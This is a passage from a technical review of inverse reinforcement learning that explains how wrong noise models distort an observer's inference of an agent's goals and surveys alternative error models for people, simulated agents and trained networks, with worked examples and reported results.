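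Arghal and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model in late 2025, in grids where most squares stayed hidden until the agent came near. Like GPT-OSS-20B, it retraced its steps unnecessarily and headed for known dead ends, but it didn't walk into walls. In its written reasoning, the model concentrated on the next step and seldom considered past moves. The check was informal, with no published error rates, and stronger models have since appeared. Hidden squares also make the optimal policy harder to compute, because the best move depends on what the agent has seen and on which unseen layouts are likely. Testing current models on the fully visible mazes would allow a direct comparison with GPT-OSS-20B's 66.6%.

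## How a wrong noise model distorts the inferred goal

Temperature noise poorly describes GPT-OSS-20B's errors in mazes and KataGo's losses to ring attacks. Using this noise model to infer a goal can be harmless or can make an observer almost certain of the wrong goal, depending on how the actual errors differ from it.

### Ten identical mistakes

Suppose an agent wants to reach the exit of a maze, and turning left at one junction loses 0.8 compared with turning right. An observer watches the agent pass this junction ten times, and it turns left every time. The observer is comparing two goals: the exit, and a rival goal that reverses the gap, so that turning left is better by 0.8. With temperature noise and β = 5, the calculation goes as follows:

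1. An agent that wants the exit turns left with probability 1/(1 + e⁴) = 0.018.
2. An agent with the rival goal turns left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982.
3. One left turn therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the rival goal by 0.982/0.018 = e⁴, or about 55.
4. Ten left turns multiply the odds by e⁴ ten times, which gives e⁴⁰, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷.

An observer who started a million to one in favor of the exit would end up more than 200 billion to one against it.

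Now suppose the observer allows a 5% chance, under either goal, that the agent has a fixed habit of taking the worse turn at this junction. If the agent wants the exit, ten left turns are certain with the habit and have a probability of 0.018¹⁰ without it. The total probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.018¹⁰, or almost exactly 0.05. If the agent has the rival goal, the habit would send it right, so ten left turns require that it has no habit and never slips, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.982¹⁰ = 0.79. The ten left turns now favor the rival goal by a factor of only 0.79/0.05, or about 16. The observer who started at a million to one in favor of the exit still favors it by about 63,000 to one.

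The two calculations differ little on the first left turn, which multiplies the odds by 55 without the allowance for a habit and by 14 with it. The distortion comes from treating the other nine turns as independent evidence, each multiplying the odds by another 55. If a habit is possible, the second turn raises the odds from 14 to 18, and the next eight lower them slightly to 16, because an agent with the rival goal would occasionally slip and turn right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, likewise warn that repeated suboptimal actions mislead an observer who assumes this kind of noise.

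Including some probability of a habit matters more than the exact value. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a habit keeps the odds below a million to one. Lowering β instead is a poor substitute, because the odds after ten left turns are e^(8β), and β would have to fall to 0.35 to bring them down to 16 to one. An agent with that β would take the wrong turn at this junction 43% of the time, and an observer who believed this would learn very little from the agent's choices elsewhere.

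Ten mistakes at ten different junctions are stronger evidence. If the rival goal reverses the gap at each junction, and habits arise independently at 5% of junctions, the odds in favor of the rival goal are 14¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹¹. But one shortcut, such as "head for the upper right", could cause all ten mistakes. If the observer gives such a shortcut a 5% chance, the odds fall back below 20. The observer therefore has to consider which mistakes could share a cause, as well as how many there are.

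### When temperature noise still finds the right optimal policies

More observations at this junction won't correct the inference, because the agent does turn left more often than right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly which departures from temperature noise an observer can safely ignore. Their theorems assume that the agent's action probabilities depend only on its current state, and that the observer has enough data to know those probabilities exactly. The theorems are about abstract agents, and the paper has no experiments on people or networks.

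An observer who assumes temperature noise can fit almost any behavior perfectly. If the agent takes every action with a probability above zero, the action values

Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s)

reproduce its policy exactly, and the reward R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′,b)] produces those action values. If the observer considers every possible reward function, a good fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that the noise model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a related point about the causal-entropy model: when the agent doesn't follow the assumed model, the inferred reward is still well defined, but it need not be the agent's own.

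Skalse and Abate use two standards to judge an inferred reward. The weaker standard requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stronger one also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

| How the agent differs from the observer's model | Same optimal policies guaranteed? | Same ranking guaranteed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β has a different value, the same in every state | Yes | Yes |
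| β varies between states but is always positive | Yes | No |
| Errors follow another formula, but the most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones | Yes | No |
| The most frequent actions are not exactly the optimal ones in some state | No | No |
| The agent has a different discount rate or different dynamics | No | No |

The condition for recovering the optimal policies is that, in every state, the actions the agent takes most often are exactly the optimal ones. This follows from the formula for Q(s,a), which gives the highest value to the agent's most frequent actions. The theorem formally requires every action to have a positive probability, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action the agent never takes as very unlikely rather than impossible.

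This condition is slightly stricter than the modal-action test because it also covers ties. For example, GPT-OSS-20B favored a route with a useless key over an equally short one. An observer who assumed temperature noise would infer that the route with the key was strictly better. That mistake is mild, since the preferred route is optimal. The mistake is worse when an agent guesses at random between a good turn and a bad one. The observer would infer that the two turns are equally good, and would therefore count a policy that always took the bad turn as optimal.

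Agents trained with an entropy bonus can also violate the condition, as did the agent that favored the worse corridor because it had more doors. An observer who assumed temperature noise on Q\* would infer that this corridor was better.

A wrong β is harmless by both standards because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward, not the ranking of policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument for entropy-seeking agents, which holds only if the rescaled reward is still within the range the observer considers.

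If β varies between states, an observer can rank flawed policies in the wrong order even after inferring the optimal policy correctly. Suppose a wrong turn loses 0.2 at a corridor, where the agent's β is 20, and 0.8 at a door, where its β is 2.5. The log-odds against a mistake are 4 at the corridor and 2 at the door. An observer who assumes β = 5 divides both by 5 and infers losses of 0.8 and 0.4. Given a choice between a policy that errs at the corridor and one that errs at the door, the observer would therefore pick the second, which actually loses four times as much.

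The other common models tolerate less error. Skalse and Abate show that if the observer assumes the agent behaves optimally, no departure from that assumption is safe by either standard. The causal-entropy model tolerates a wrong weight on entropy but, by the ranking standard, no other error.

Bajgar and colleagues tested their inference method on simulated grid-world experts with four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behavior. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed that the expert was less reliable than it was. Overall, a slight underestimate of β was better than an overestimate. This fits the ten-mistakes example, where a higher β gives every action more weight, including the mistakes.

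### What the noise model adds when an agent is still learning

An agent in training makes mistakes partly because it hasn't yet learned which actions are rewarded. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from watching such an agent without seeing its rewards. This work is also purely theoretical.

They first assume only that the agent's average regret per step shrinks toward zero. In a task with a single state, the observer can then do well by simply guessing that the agent's latest action is the best one. The total regret from acting on these guesses is at most one unit more than the agent's. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards, because once the agent has settled on the best button, it behaves the same whether the next-best button gives slightly less reward or none at all.

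Suppose an agent's value estimates converge to the true values, and it chooses actions with temperature noise, so it takes higher-valued actions more often. An observer can then infer how much better one action is than another from how often the agent takes each. This inference depends on the noise model, so an observer with the wrong model can correctly identify the best action but misjudge how much worse the others are.

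### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

The observer must also make assumptions about how strongly the agent discounts later rewards and where it expects each action to lead. Skalse and Abate prove that if either assumption is wrong, none of the three standard models is guaranteed to yield the right optimal policies. For discounting, the only exception is an environment where the agent's actions never affect the next state.

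To see why, take a reward function R₁ and add the usual shaping term for a discount rate of γ₁:

R₂ = R₁ + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent with discount rate γ₁ behaves identically under R₁ and R₂. For any other rate γ₂, we can rewrite the same expression as

R₂ = R₁ + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) + [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)]

The part in square brackets does not affect an agent with discount rate γ₂, but the middle term is a real bonus for entering state s′. If the rates are 0.99 and 0.98 and Φ is 1,000 for one room, the bonus is 10, as much as the maze agent gets for reaching the exit. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.98 sees the same behavior from an agent with reward R₁ and an agent with reward R₂, and so reaches the same answer for both. But the two rewards can lead to different behavior at a rate of 0.98, and when they do, the answer is wrong for at least one of the agents.

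A wrong model of the environment's dynamics causes a similar problem. Suppose a lever opens a door half the time. A reward of 2 when the door opens and 0 when it stays shut averages 1 per pull, and so does a reward of 1 for every pull. An agent that knows the lever's odds will behave the same way under either reward. If the door opened 90% of the time, the averages would be 1.8 and 1, so an agent offered an alternative worth 1.4 would choose the lever under the first reward and the alternative under the second. An observer who has the wrong odds for the lever therefore can't be sure of inferring a reward with the right optimal policies.

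In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had expected in 2023. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, tied to how much an agent could lose by pursuing one instead of the other. However close the assumed discount rate or dynamics are to the truth, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and at that distance the two rewards are almost unrelated.

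A tiny error in measuring the agent's policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. If two actions differ in value by 0.001 and β is 5, the agent chooses the better one 50.1% of the time, so a small sampling error is enough to make the other action look better.

These are worst-case results, and they depend on unusual rewards. With the shaping term, a smaller error in the discount rate requires a larger Φ to have the same effect. Skalse and Abate say their proof about measurement errors shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. An observer can exclude many such cases by considering only rewards of moderate size. The theorems establish what an observer can't guarantee, but they don't give the typical size of the error.

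### Simulated agents with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the size of the error in simulations. They needed to know both the true goal and the true bias, so instead of recruiting people they computed the behavior of artificial demonstrators, none of which was a trained network.

Chan and colleagues started with a rational demonstrator, which follows the Bellman equation, and altered one part of the equation at a time. For example, changing the transition probabilities produced demonstrators that were too optimistic or overestimated their control over events. Stopping the calculation after h steps produced a myopic demonstrator, which ignores any reward more than h steps away. An observer then watched a short run of behavior and updated its beliefs about a list of candidate goals. The researchers scored the observer by log loss, −log p, where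 p is its final probability for the true goal, so lower scores are better.

When the observer knew the bias, it often made the goal easier to infer. The experiments covered several kinds of bias in 20 randomly generated environments with 64 candidate goals each. After 30 observed actions, every kind except one based on loss aversion led to better inference than perfect rationality at one or more strengths.

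In a 5 × 5 grid world with holes to avoid and two rewards, a rational demonstrator always takes a detour around a hole to the larger reward, worth 4. Its behavior is the same whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or nothing. A myopic demonstrator with h = 5 goes to the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so an observer who knows about the myopia can tell the two cases apart.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four candidate goals. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them. The observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as guessing uniformly among the four (log 4 = 1.386). A driver that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when its goal put enough weight on speed. This reduced the log loss to 0.690, about the same as guessing between two goals.

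When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality with β = 10, inference became much worse, sometimes worse than ignoring the behavior. In the grid world, a myopic demonstrator with a horizon h of 4 or less headed for the smaller reward because the larger one was beyond its horizon. The observer inferred that the smaller reward was worth nearly as much as the larger one, because a noisily rational demonstrator would take that path only if it were.

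This is worse than making no inference. Suppose the rewards are worth 1 and 4, with no discounting and no chance of slipping on the ice. With β = 10, the observer thinks an agent with this goal would choose the smaller reward with a probability of about e⁻³⁰. After seeing that choice, the observer's log loss is over 30. An observer who ignored the behavior and treated the grid world's 25 candidate goals as equally likely would have a log loss of only log 25 ≈ 3.2.

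An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. The observer usually inferred the goal better when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better than with noisy rationality when it confused two forms of myopia, a short planning horizon and a steep discount rate. These results are more encouraging than the theorems about wrong discount rates, probably partly because the theorems allow any reward function, however extreme, while these simulations used short lists of moderate ones.

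The simulations don't separate the harm caused by the form of the noise model from the harm caused by setting β at 10. A lower β would have made the observer less confident in the wrong goal. The observer's successes with the "correct" model may not carry over to trained networks, because that model was the same program that had generated the behavior, and nobody has an equally exact model of a trained network's errors.

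### Can behavior alone separate goals from biases?

A natural response is to infer the goal and the pattern of errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this can't work without further assumptions. They write about human preferences, but most of the argument applies to any agent. It has five premises:

1. Behavior comes from a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.
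2. Every reward function is part of some explanation. Whatever R is, we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.
3. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the agent wants nothing and its planner always produces π. Another is that the agent is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what it does, with a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for any other. A third is that it wants the opposite and always picks the worst action.
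4. Reversing an explanation hardly changes its complexity. If an agent pursues R sensibly, an agent that wants −R and gets everything backwards behaves in the same way, and its description is about as long.
5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that neither the behavior nor a preference for simplicity will lead an observer to the reasonable explanation. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about the goal or the planner that don't come from observation. More data can't help, because they already assume that the observer knows the agent's policy completely.

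The argument for the second premise is immediate. The next two premises depend on measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward pair. Any pair that explains the behavior also gives us a program for π, since we can apply the planner to the reward. This means no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The absurd explanations need only that description and a few more lines, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, which barely changes its length.

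The fifth premise is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. A reasonable account of a person has to specify many biases and how strong each one is. They give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for turning behavior into goals and biases.

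The fifth premise may be false. The shortest program that produces an agent's behavior might represent a goal and plan toward it, in which case the reasonable explanation could be close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence concerns human biases, so the premise needs a separate argument for trained networks. AlphaZero's training reward takes only a few lines to write down, but a full description of its mistakes could be very long. Even if the fifth premise is false, that doesn't refute the fourth, and confusing a goal with its opposite is the most harmful error an observer can make.

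"About as long" might not be close enough, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the reversed explanation needed ten more bits, it would start out about 1,000 times less likely than the other. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed explanation could be the shorter one. Further observations wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behavior.

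A more practical reply is that people infer each other's goals all the time. *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* accepts that the result seems highly theoretical for this reason, but argues that it still matters. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people can infer each other's goals because they share normative assumptions. Those assumptions may be less reliable for networks. Someone who saw a strong Go player lose a large ring of stones might reasonably suspect that the player had lost on purpose, but that would be wrong about KataGo.

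Noise models are normative assumptions. In a single choice between actions, a reward R with β = 5 and the opposite reward −R with β = −5 produce the same probabilities, so an observer must assume that β is positive. Skalse and Abate's condition on the most frequent actions is also an assumption that behavior alone can't confirm.

Researchers who study a trained network usually have evidence beyond its behavior, such as the training reward or the network's internal activity. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't cover this evidence. Researchers still need assumptions to interpret it, because an agent such as the one in CoinRun can learn a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach.

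### When the agent's model of the world is unknown

A mistaken belief can cause an unexpected action even when an agent plans correctly and has an ordinary goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer who knew an agent's goal could predict its behavior in a new environment if the agent made no planning errors. Their results are mathematical and use invented examples rather than trained networks.

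The analysis assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the best action according to that model. It also assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the training environment. The observer can see those effects but not the model.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure has two possible values and also affects recovery. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one of these values, which 40% of the training patients had naturally. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that make identical predictions for the training patients but disagree about the new ones:

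| Patients | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would give the new patients treatment 1, and an AI with the second would give them treatment 0. An observer could not tell from the training behavior which model the AI had. An observer who expected treatment 1 and saw treatment 0 might wrongly conclude that the AI had a different goal.

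The observer can still narrow down what the AI believes. Among all training patients, 40% had the relevant blood pressure and recovered with treatment 1, and 20% had it and recovered with treatment 0. The other 60% of patients had the other blood pressure, so the training data don't show whether all, some or none of them would recover on the second drug. The AI's expected recovery rate is therefore between 40% and 100% for treatment 1, and between 20% and 80% for treatment 0. Because the ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice.

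Bellot and colleagues prove that, for changes that fix a variable at a known value, an observer can rule out an action if and only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Ruling out an action is easier when the new situation was common in training. Suppose 90% of the training patients had the relevant blood pressure, and 80% of all patients had it and recovered with treatment 1, compared with 30% for treatment 0. The possible recovery rates would then be 80% to 90% for treatment 1 and 30% to 40% for treatment 0, so the AI would certainly choose treatment 1.

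Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the ranges, and so can knowing which variables affect which others. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer doesn't know how the AI will interpret this, the observer can't rule out any action.

Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption of perfect planning. They consider an agent that reliably avoids an action only when it is worse than an alternative by more than λ, so the observer can rule something out only if the ranges are at least λ apart. The agent may also pursue a proxy for the intended goal. In the medical example, the observer originally knows that the AI considers treatment 1 at most 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0. If the AI pursues a proxy that agrees with recovery in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers, the limit rises to 64 points. With no known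 relationship between the proxy and recovery, it rises to 100 points, and the observer cannot tell from the training behavior which treatment the AI will prefer.

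## Noise models that can represent the observed errors

An observer who doubts that temperature noise fits an agent needs another formula for the probability of each action under each candidate goal. Researchers have proposed several, most of which describe people. Nearly all the tests of these formulas used people or simulated agents rather than networks trained to pursue a goal.

### Random errors with uneven rates

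The smallest change to temperature noise gives each state its own β:

π(a|s) = exp(β(s)Q\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β(s)Q\*(s,b))

A state-dependent β(s) can describe an agent that makes few errors in corridors and many at doors, but if β(s) is always positive, it can't describe an agent whose most likely action is wrong.

Letting β vary by state makes goals harder to infer. At a junction with two exits, the agent's choices determine only the product of β(s) and the difference in value between the exits. If the agent rarely turns left, the left exit may be much worse than the right, or it may be only slightly worse and the agent may be choosing with little noise.

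*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* reduces the number of unknowns by making β a weighted sum of features of the state, such as whether it has a door. The reward is another weighted sum of the same features. Because the formula multiplies the two sums, swapping them changes nothing, so one agent's behavior cannot show which of them is the reward. The paper proposes observing several agents that share a goal but differ in skill, and treating what they have in common as the goal. This kind of model recovered the right weights in one simulated gridworld, but the author did not manage to run the planned experiments, including those on human data.

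Researchers could easily produce such a group by training several networks on the same reward from different random starting points. But separately trained networks can share weaknesses, as the tic-tac-toe agents did, and researchers using this method could mistake a shared weakness for part of the goal.

Even a single unknown β adds computation. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) infers β and the goal together, using entropy-seeking values that depend on both, so an observer with 50 candidate goals and ten candidate βs would have to solve the task 500 times. *Informed Posterior Sampling* (2023) defines an expert with a separate β in each state, but uses one β for all states when the learner doesn't know the expert's βs.

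A second model adds random lapses. With probability ε the agent ignores values and picks any of the A actions at random:

π(a|s) = (1 − ε) × exp(βQ\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s,b)) + ε/A

The error rate then has a minimum that stays the same however high the stakes are. With two actions and ε = 4%, the agent picks the worse action at least 2% of the time, even when that action is disastrous. A single action can therefore change the odds between two goals by a factor of at most 0.98/0.02 = 49. Under temperature noise with β = 5, one action with a value gap of 4 could change them by a factor of 485 million. But lapses are independent, so ten identical mistakes can still change the odds by a factor of 49¹⁰.

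Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, let the lapse rate vary by state and by demonstrator:

π(a|s) = ρ(s)π\*(a|s) + (1 − ρ(s))/A

Here π\* is the optimal policy and ρ(s), between 0 and 1, is the demonstrator's expertise in state s. The method learns which skills each state requires and which skills each demonstrator has, then calculates expertise from how well they match. Beliaev and colleagues tested it on simulated gridworld data and on recordings of people controlling robots and playing chess endgames. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average gain of 7% in final reward.

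Their method learns a policy to imitate, not a reward, and that policy can also be ambiguous. An agent that turns left 80% of the time may be following a policy that always turns left, with ρ = 0.6, or a policy that turns left 80% of the time, without any lapses. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can recover the optimal policy if it is given the skills each state requires and those requirements overlap enough between states. These conditions are easier to meet with more demonstrators.

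### Errors that persist

Neither change deals with habits, because both models treat repeated choices as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the noise to whole policies instead. The agent draws a policy once and keeps it, with

p(π) ∝ μ(π) exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward and μ(π) is the weight it has before rewards count. Laidlaw and Dragan choose μ to favor policies that nearly always do the same thing in a given state.

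Suppose again that turning left at a junction loses 0.8 for an agent that wants the exit, with β = 5 and the weighting that Laidlaw and Dragan used in most of their experiments. The agent has an 8% chance of turning left on its first visit. After one left turn, the chance of another is 48%, and after three it is 83%. If a rival goal reverses the value gap, one left turn multiplies the odds in favor of the rival over the exit by about 11, and ten left turns multiply them by about 47. However many times the agent turns left, the factor never exceeds e⁴, or about 55, which temperature noise reaches after a single turn, so under this model a habit provides roughly as much evidence as one turn does under temperature noise.

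The calculation is easy for one junction but not for a large task, where the number of possible policies is enormous. Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a network that receives a list of random numbers along with the state. Each list produces a different policy, and training rewards the network for policies that are successful and varied. In their main experiments, they ran 50,000 of these policies for one episode each and trained another network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. An observer comparing several goals would need a separate distribution for each.

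Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution on simulated agents and on people. The simulated agents carried apples around an obstacle, and each had a side it usually passed on. The people played *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, in three kitchens. Temperature noise predicted their moves no better than chance, while the policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other players. Part of the difference came from moments when players stood still, and with those left out, temperature noise predicted better but still did worse than the other two. The reward was known in every test. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test networks with unknown goals, and they left goal inference for later work.

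Their weighting treats each state separately. In a maze where the losses at different junctions add up, the exact formula therefore treats habits at different junctions as unrelated. If one shortcut causes mistakes at ten junctions, the observer will count it ten times. The approximating network may link similar states, but the formula does not require it to.

A short program can link states explicitly, since a single rule such as "head for the upper right" applies at every junction. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, have a language model write many Python programs that might explain an agent's actions. Each program λ chooses one action per step, and the model of its errors is

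P(a|s,λ) = 1 − ε for the program's action, and ε/(A − 1) for each other action

The method weights each program by the product of these probabilities and a prior that favors short programs. Jha and colleagues tested it on ten hand-written programs in a gridworld, on people in the same gridworld, and on language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. They report accuracy up to 50% better than competing methods. The household test is a rare application of an alternative model to language-model agents. It measured how well the method predicted actions, not goals, so inferring a goal would still require knowing which programs each goal tends to produce.

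### Limited planning

Some mistakes happen because the best action takes a long search to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze with two stars. The agent prefers the orange star when both are easy to find, but takes the blue one when finding the orange star requires a harder search. The best route is as short as before, so the value gap is the same and a temperature noise model predicts no change.

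Their model treats the amount of planning as an unknown to infer along with the goal:

π(a|s) = Σ_n p(n) π_n(a|s; R)

Here π_n is the agent's choice after n steps of planning for reward R, and p(n) is the probability that it plans for that long. Many planning methods don't need a separate run for each value of n, because each step builds on the last. A single run of 20 steps gives the agent's choice for every budget from 1 to 20. The observer has to know or guess which planning method the agent uses.

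In the maze test, five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their held-out moves, compared with 20% for temperature noise, and recovered their search depths almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining mispredictions came from errors in the inferred rewards, and those rewards are what matter for goal inference. The test also favored the budget model because the same formula had generated the data.

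On human data the gains were small or absent. In chess, the model predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% to 43.8% for a competing model that adjusted a different search setting. In a game where one player describes a color to another, the model did 0.1 percentage points better than temperature noise when the researchers grouped players by skill, and 0.8 points worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty. The inferred budgets still made sense, because they rose with chess players' ratings and with the time allowed for each move.

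AlphaZero-style agents are natural candidates for this model because their search is explicit and its length is known. A search budget explains the six-heap Nim mistake, which longer search corrected, much better than the five-heap mistake, which persisted through millions of simulations. Language models are harder to fit. In the grid world, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning replaced good moves with bad ones almost as often as it replaced bad moves with good ones, so a planning method that improves with every step would describe it poorly.

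### Mistaken beliefs

An agent can also plan well from a wrong picture of the world. To model this, the observer replaces Q\* with the value the agent would calculate from its own beliefs:

Q̃(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T̃(s′|s,a) max_b Q̃(s′,b), with π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ̃(s,a))

The agent assigns probability T̃(s′|s,a) to reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the first maze, the left-hand route to the exit takes six steps. If the agent believes it takes three, it values turning left at 7 and turning right at 6. With β = 5, it turns left 99.3% of the time. Someone who knew only the true map might conclude that the agent wanted the coin in the left corridor. Moving the coin to the other corridor would help distinguish the two explanations, since a coin-seeker would follow it and an agent with this false belief would still turn left.

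*Informed Posterior Sampling* uses a perceived value function like this one and assumes the learner knows how knowledgeable the expert is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) instead lets each demonstrator misjudge the reward and gives each a separate β.

This flexibility adds unknowns that can compensate for a wrong goal, as in the medical example where two causal models fit the same training behavior. Researchers can get some evidence from networks that they can't get from people, by reading a value head or training probes on internal activity. KataGo's estimate that it was almost certain to win, just before it lost its ring of stones, is good evidence of a mistaken belief rather than a goal of losing. Probes are weaker evidence, since the network may not use the information they find.

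### Learning the pattern of errors from examples

All these models assume a particular kind of error. Researchers can instead collect behavior on tasks with known goals and learn what the errors look like. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers used such tasks to estimate β for individual people, or people's beliefs about how actions affect the world.

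Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner. They trained a network f with weights θ to turn a map w and a reward R into a policy, then held it fixed and searched for the reward that best explained a new policy:

1. Choose θ to minimize Σ L(f_θ(w_i,R_i), π_i) over tasks with known rewards.
2. Choose R to minimize L(f_θ(w,R), π) for a task with an unknown reward.

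L is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the predicted policy matches the observed one. The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents in 14 × 14 gridworlds. Some were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged how reliably their moves would work, and half of the twelve had temperature noise. The researchers trained the planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards and inferred the rewards for another 1,000. Each method's score was the true reward obtained by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum.

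| How the planner was chosen | Average share of maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| Trained to imitate optimal behavior | 67% |
| Trained to imitate temperature noise | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Started near optimal, then learned together with the unknown rewards | 86% |
| Learned from scratch together with the unknown rewards | 3% |

Learning the demonstrator's errors helped, but using a network as the planner reduced the reward recovered. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning program recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned planner recovered 87%. But the exact program recovered only 9% when the otherwise optimal demonstrator had temperature noise.

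Schwarzer and colleagues skip the planner and train a network to predict rewards directly from behavior. Given N recorded trajectories τ, it minimizes

E[ (g(s, f(τ₁,…,τ_N)) − R(s))² ]

where f summarizes the behavior and g predicts the reward of state s. With enough data and a suitable network, the prediction approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behavior. On the gridworld test that Shah and colleagues designed, this method matched or beat the learned planner for every demonstrator.

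They also used simulated robot arms with scripted errors. In one test the arm always reached for a point some distance from the true goal, or on the opposite side of the workspace. The method still produced nearly optimal policies, because the error followed a rule that the method could learn and reverse. Heavy random noise did more damage. A systematic error can therefore be less harmful than a random one of similar size, if the observer has seen enough examples of it.

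This approach needs many such examples. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labeled with rewards. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and place it, and the demonstrations showed it circling a wrong position. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 78% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled states each, the figure fell to 2%. The behavior must also come from the same distribution in training and in use, so examples from one kind of agent may mislead an observer about another. The experiments, like those of Shah and colleagues, used only simulated demonstrators.

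### Training networks on each candidate goal

A researcher can train a set of comparable networks on each candidate reward and use their actual behavior as the noise model. This is close to raising a group of people to want only the coin and then counting their mistakes, which nobody can do. The proposal follows from the work on learned errors, but it has no published tests.

With N networks trained on reward R, the probability of the observed actions is approximately

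P(actions|R) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i Π_t π_i(a_t|s_t)

The observer first calculates how probable the whole sequence would be for each network, then averages over networks, and this order matters. Suppose that 3 of 20 networks trained to reach the exit always turn left at a certain junction and the other 17 never do, while all 20 networks trained to reach the coin turn left. Ten left turns favor the coin by 20 to 3, or about 7 to 1. Averaging first would give every network trained to reach the exit an independent 15% chance of turning left on each visit, so ten left turns would favor the coin by about 170 million to 1.

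The compute required is the number of goals times the number of networks per goal times the compute to train each network. This is feasible for small mazes, where Brown and Young tested 298 agents, but not for a frontier language model. A small sample also limits the strength of the conclusion. Even if none of the 20 exit-seeking networks had turned left, the true share that turn left could be as high as 14%.

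The comparison networks must also match the original in everything that affects errors. In the tic-tac-toe, maze and Oware experiments, this included the starting positions, the earlier stages of training and the size of the network. Smaller copies would take less compute but could err in different places.

Even with perfect copies of a network for comparison, an observer can identify only the reward used in training, and the network may have learned a different goal. Copies of the CoinRun agent would also run past a moved coin, so the observer would correctly conclude that the training reward was for coins. To learn whether the agent pursues coins, the researcher needs comparison networks trained in levels where getting the coin and reaching the end of the level require different behavior.

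### Matching the model to the errors

The pattern of mistakes narrows the choice, although two patterns can occur in the same agent.

| Observed pattern | Suitable noise model | Tests of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes become rarer as value gaps grow, at the same rate everywhere | Temperature noise with one β | People, simulated agents and networks, often with a poor fit |
| Mistakes are random and the best action is modal, but some kinds of state have more | β that varies by state | One simulated example |
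| A few mistakes remain however high the stakes | Random lapses | Simulated agents and people |
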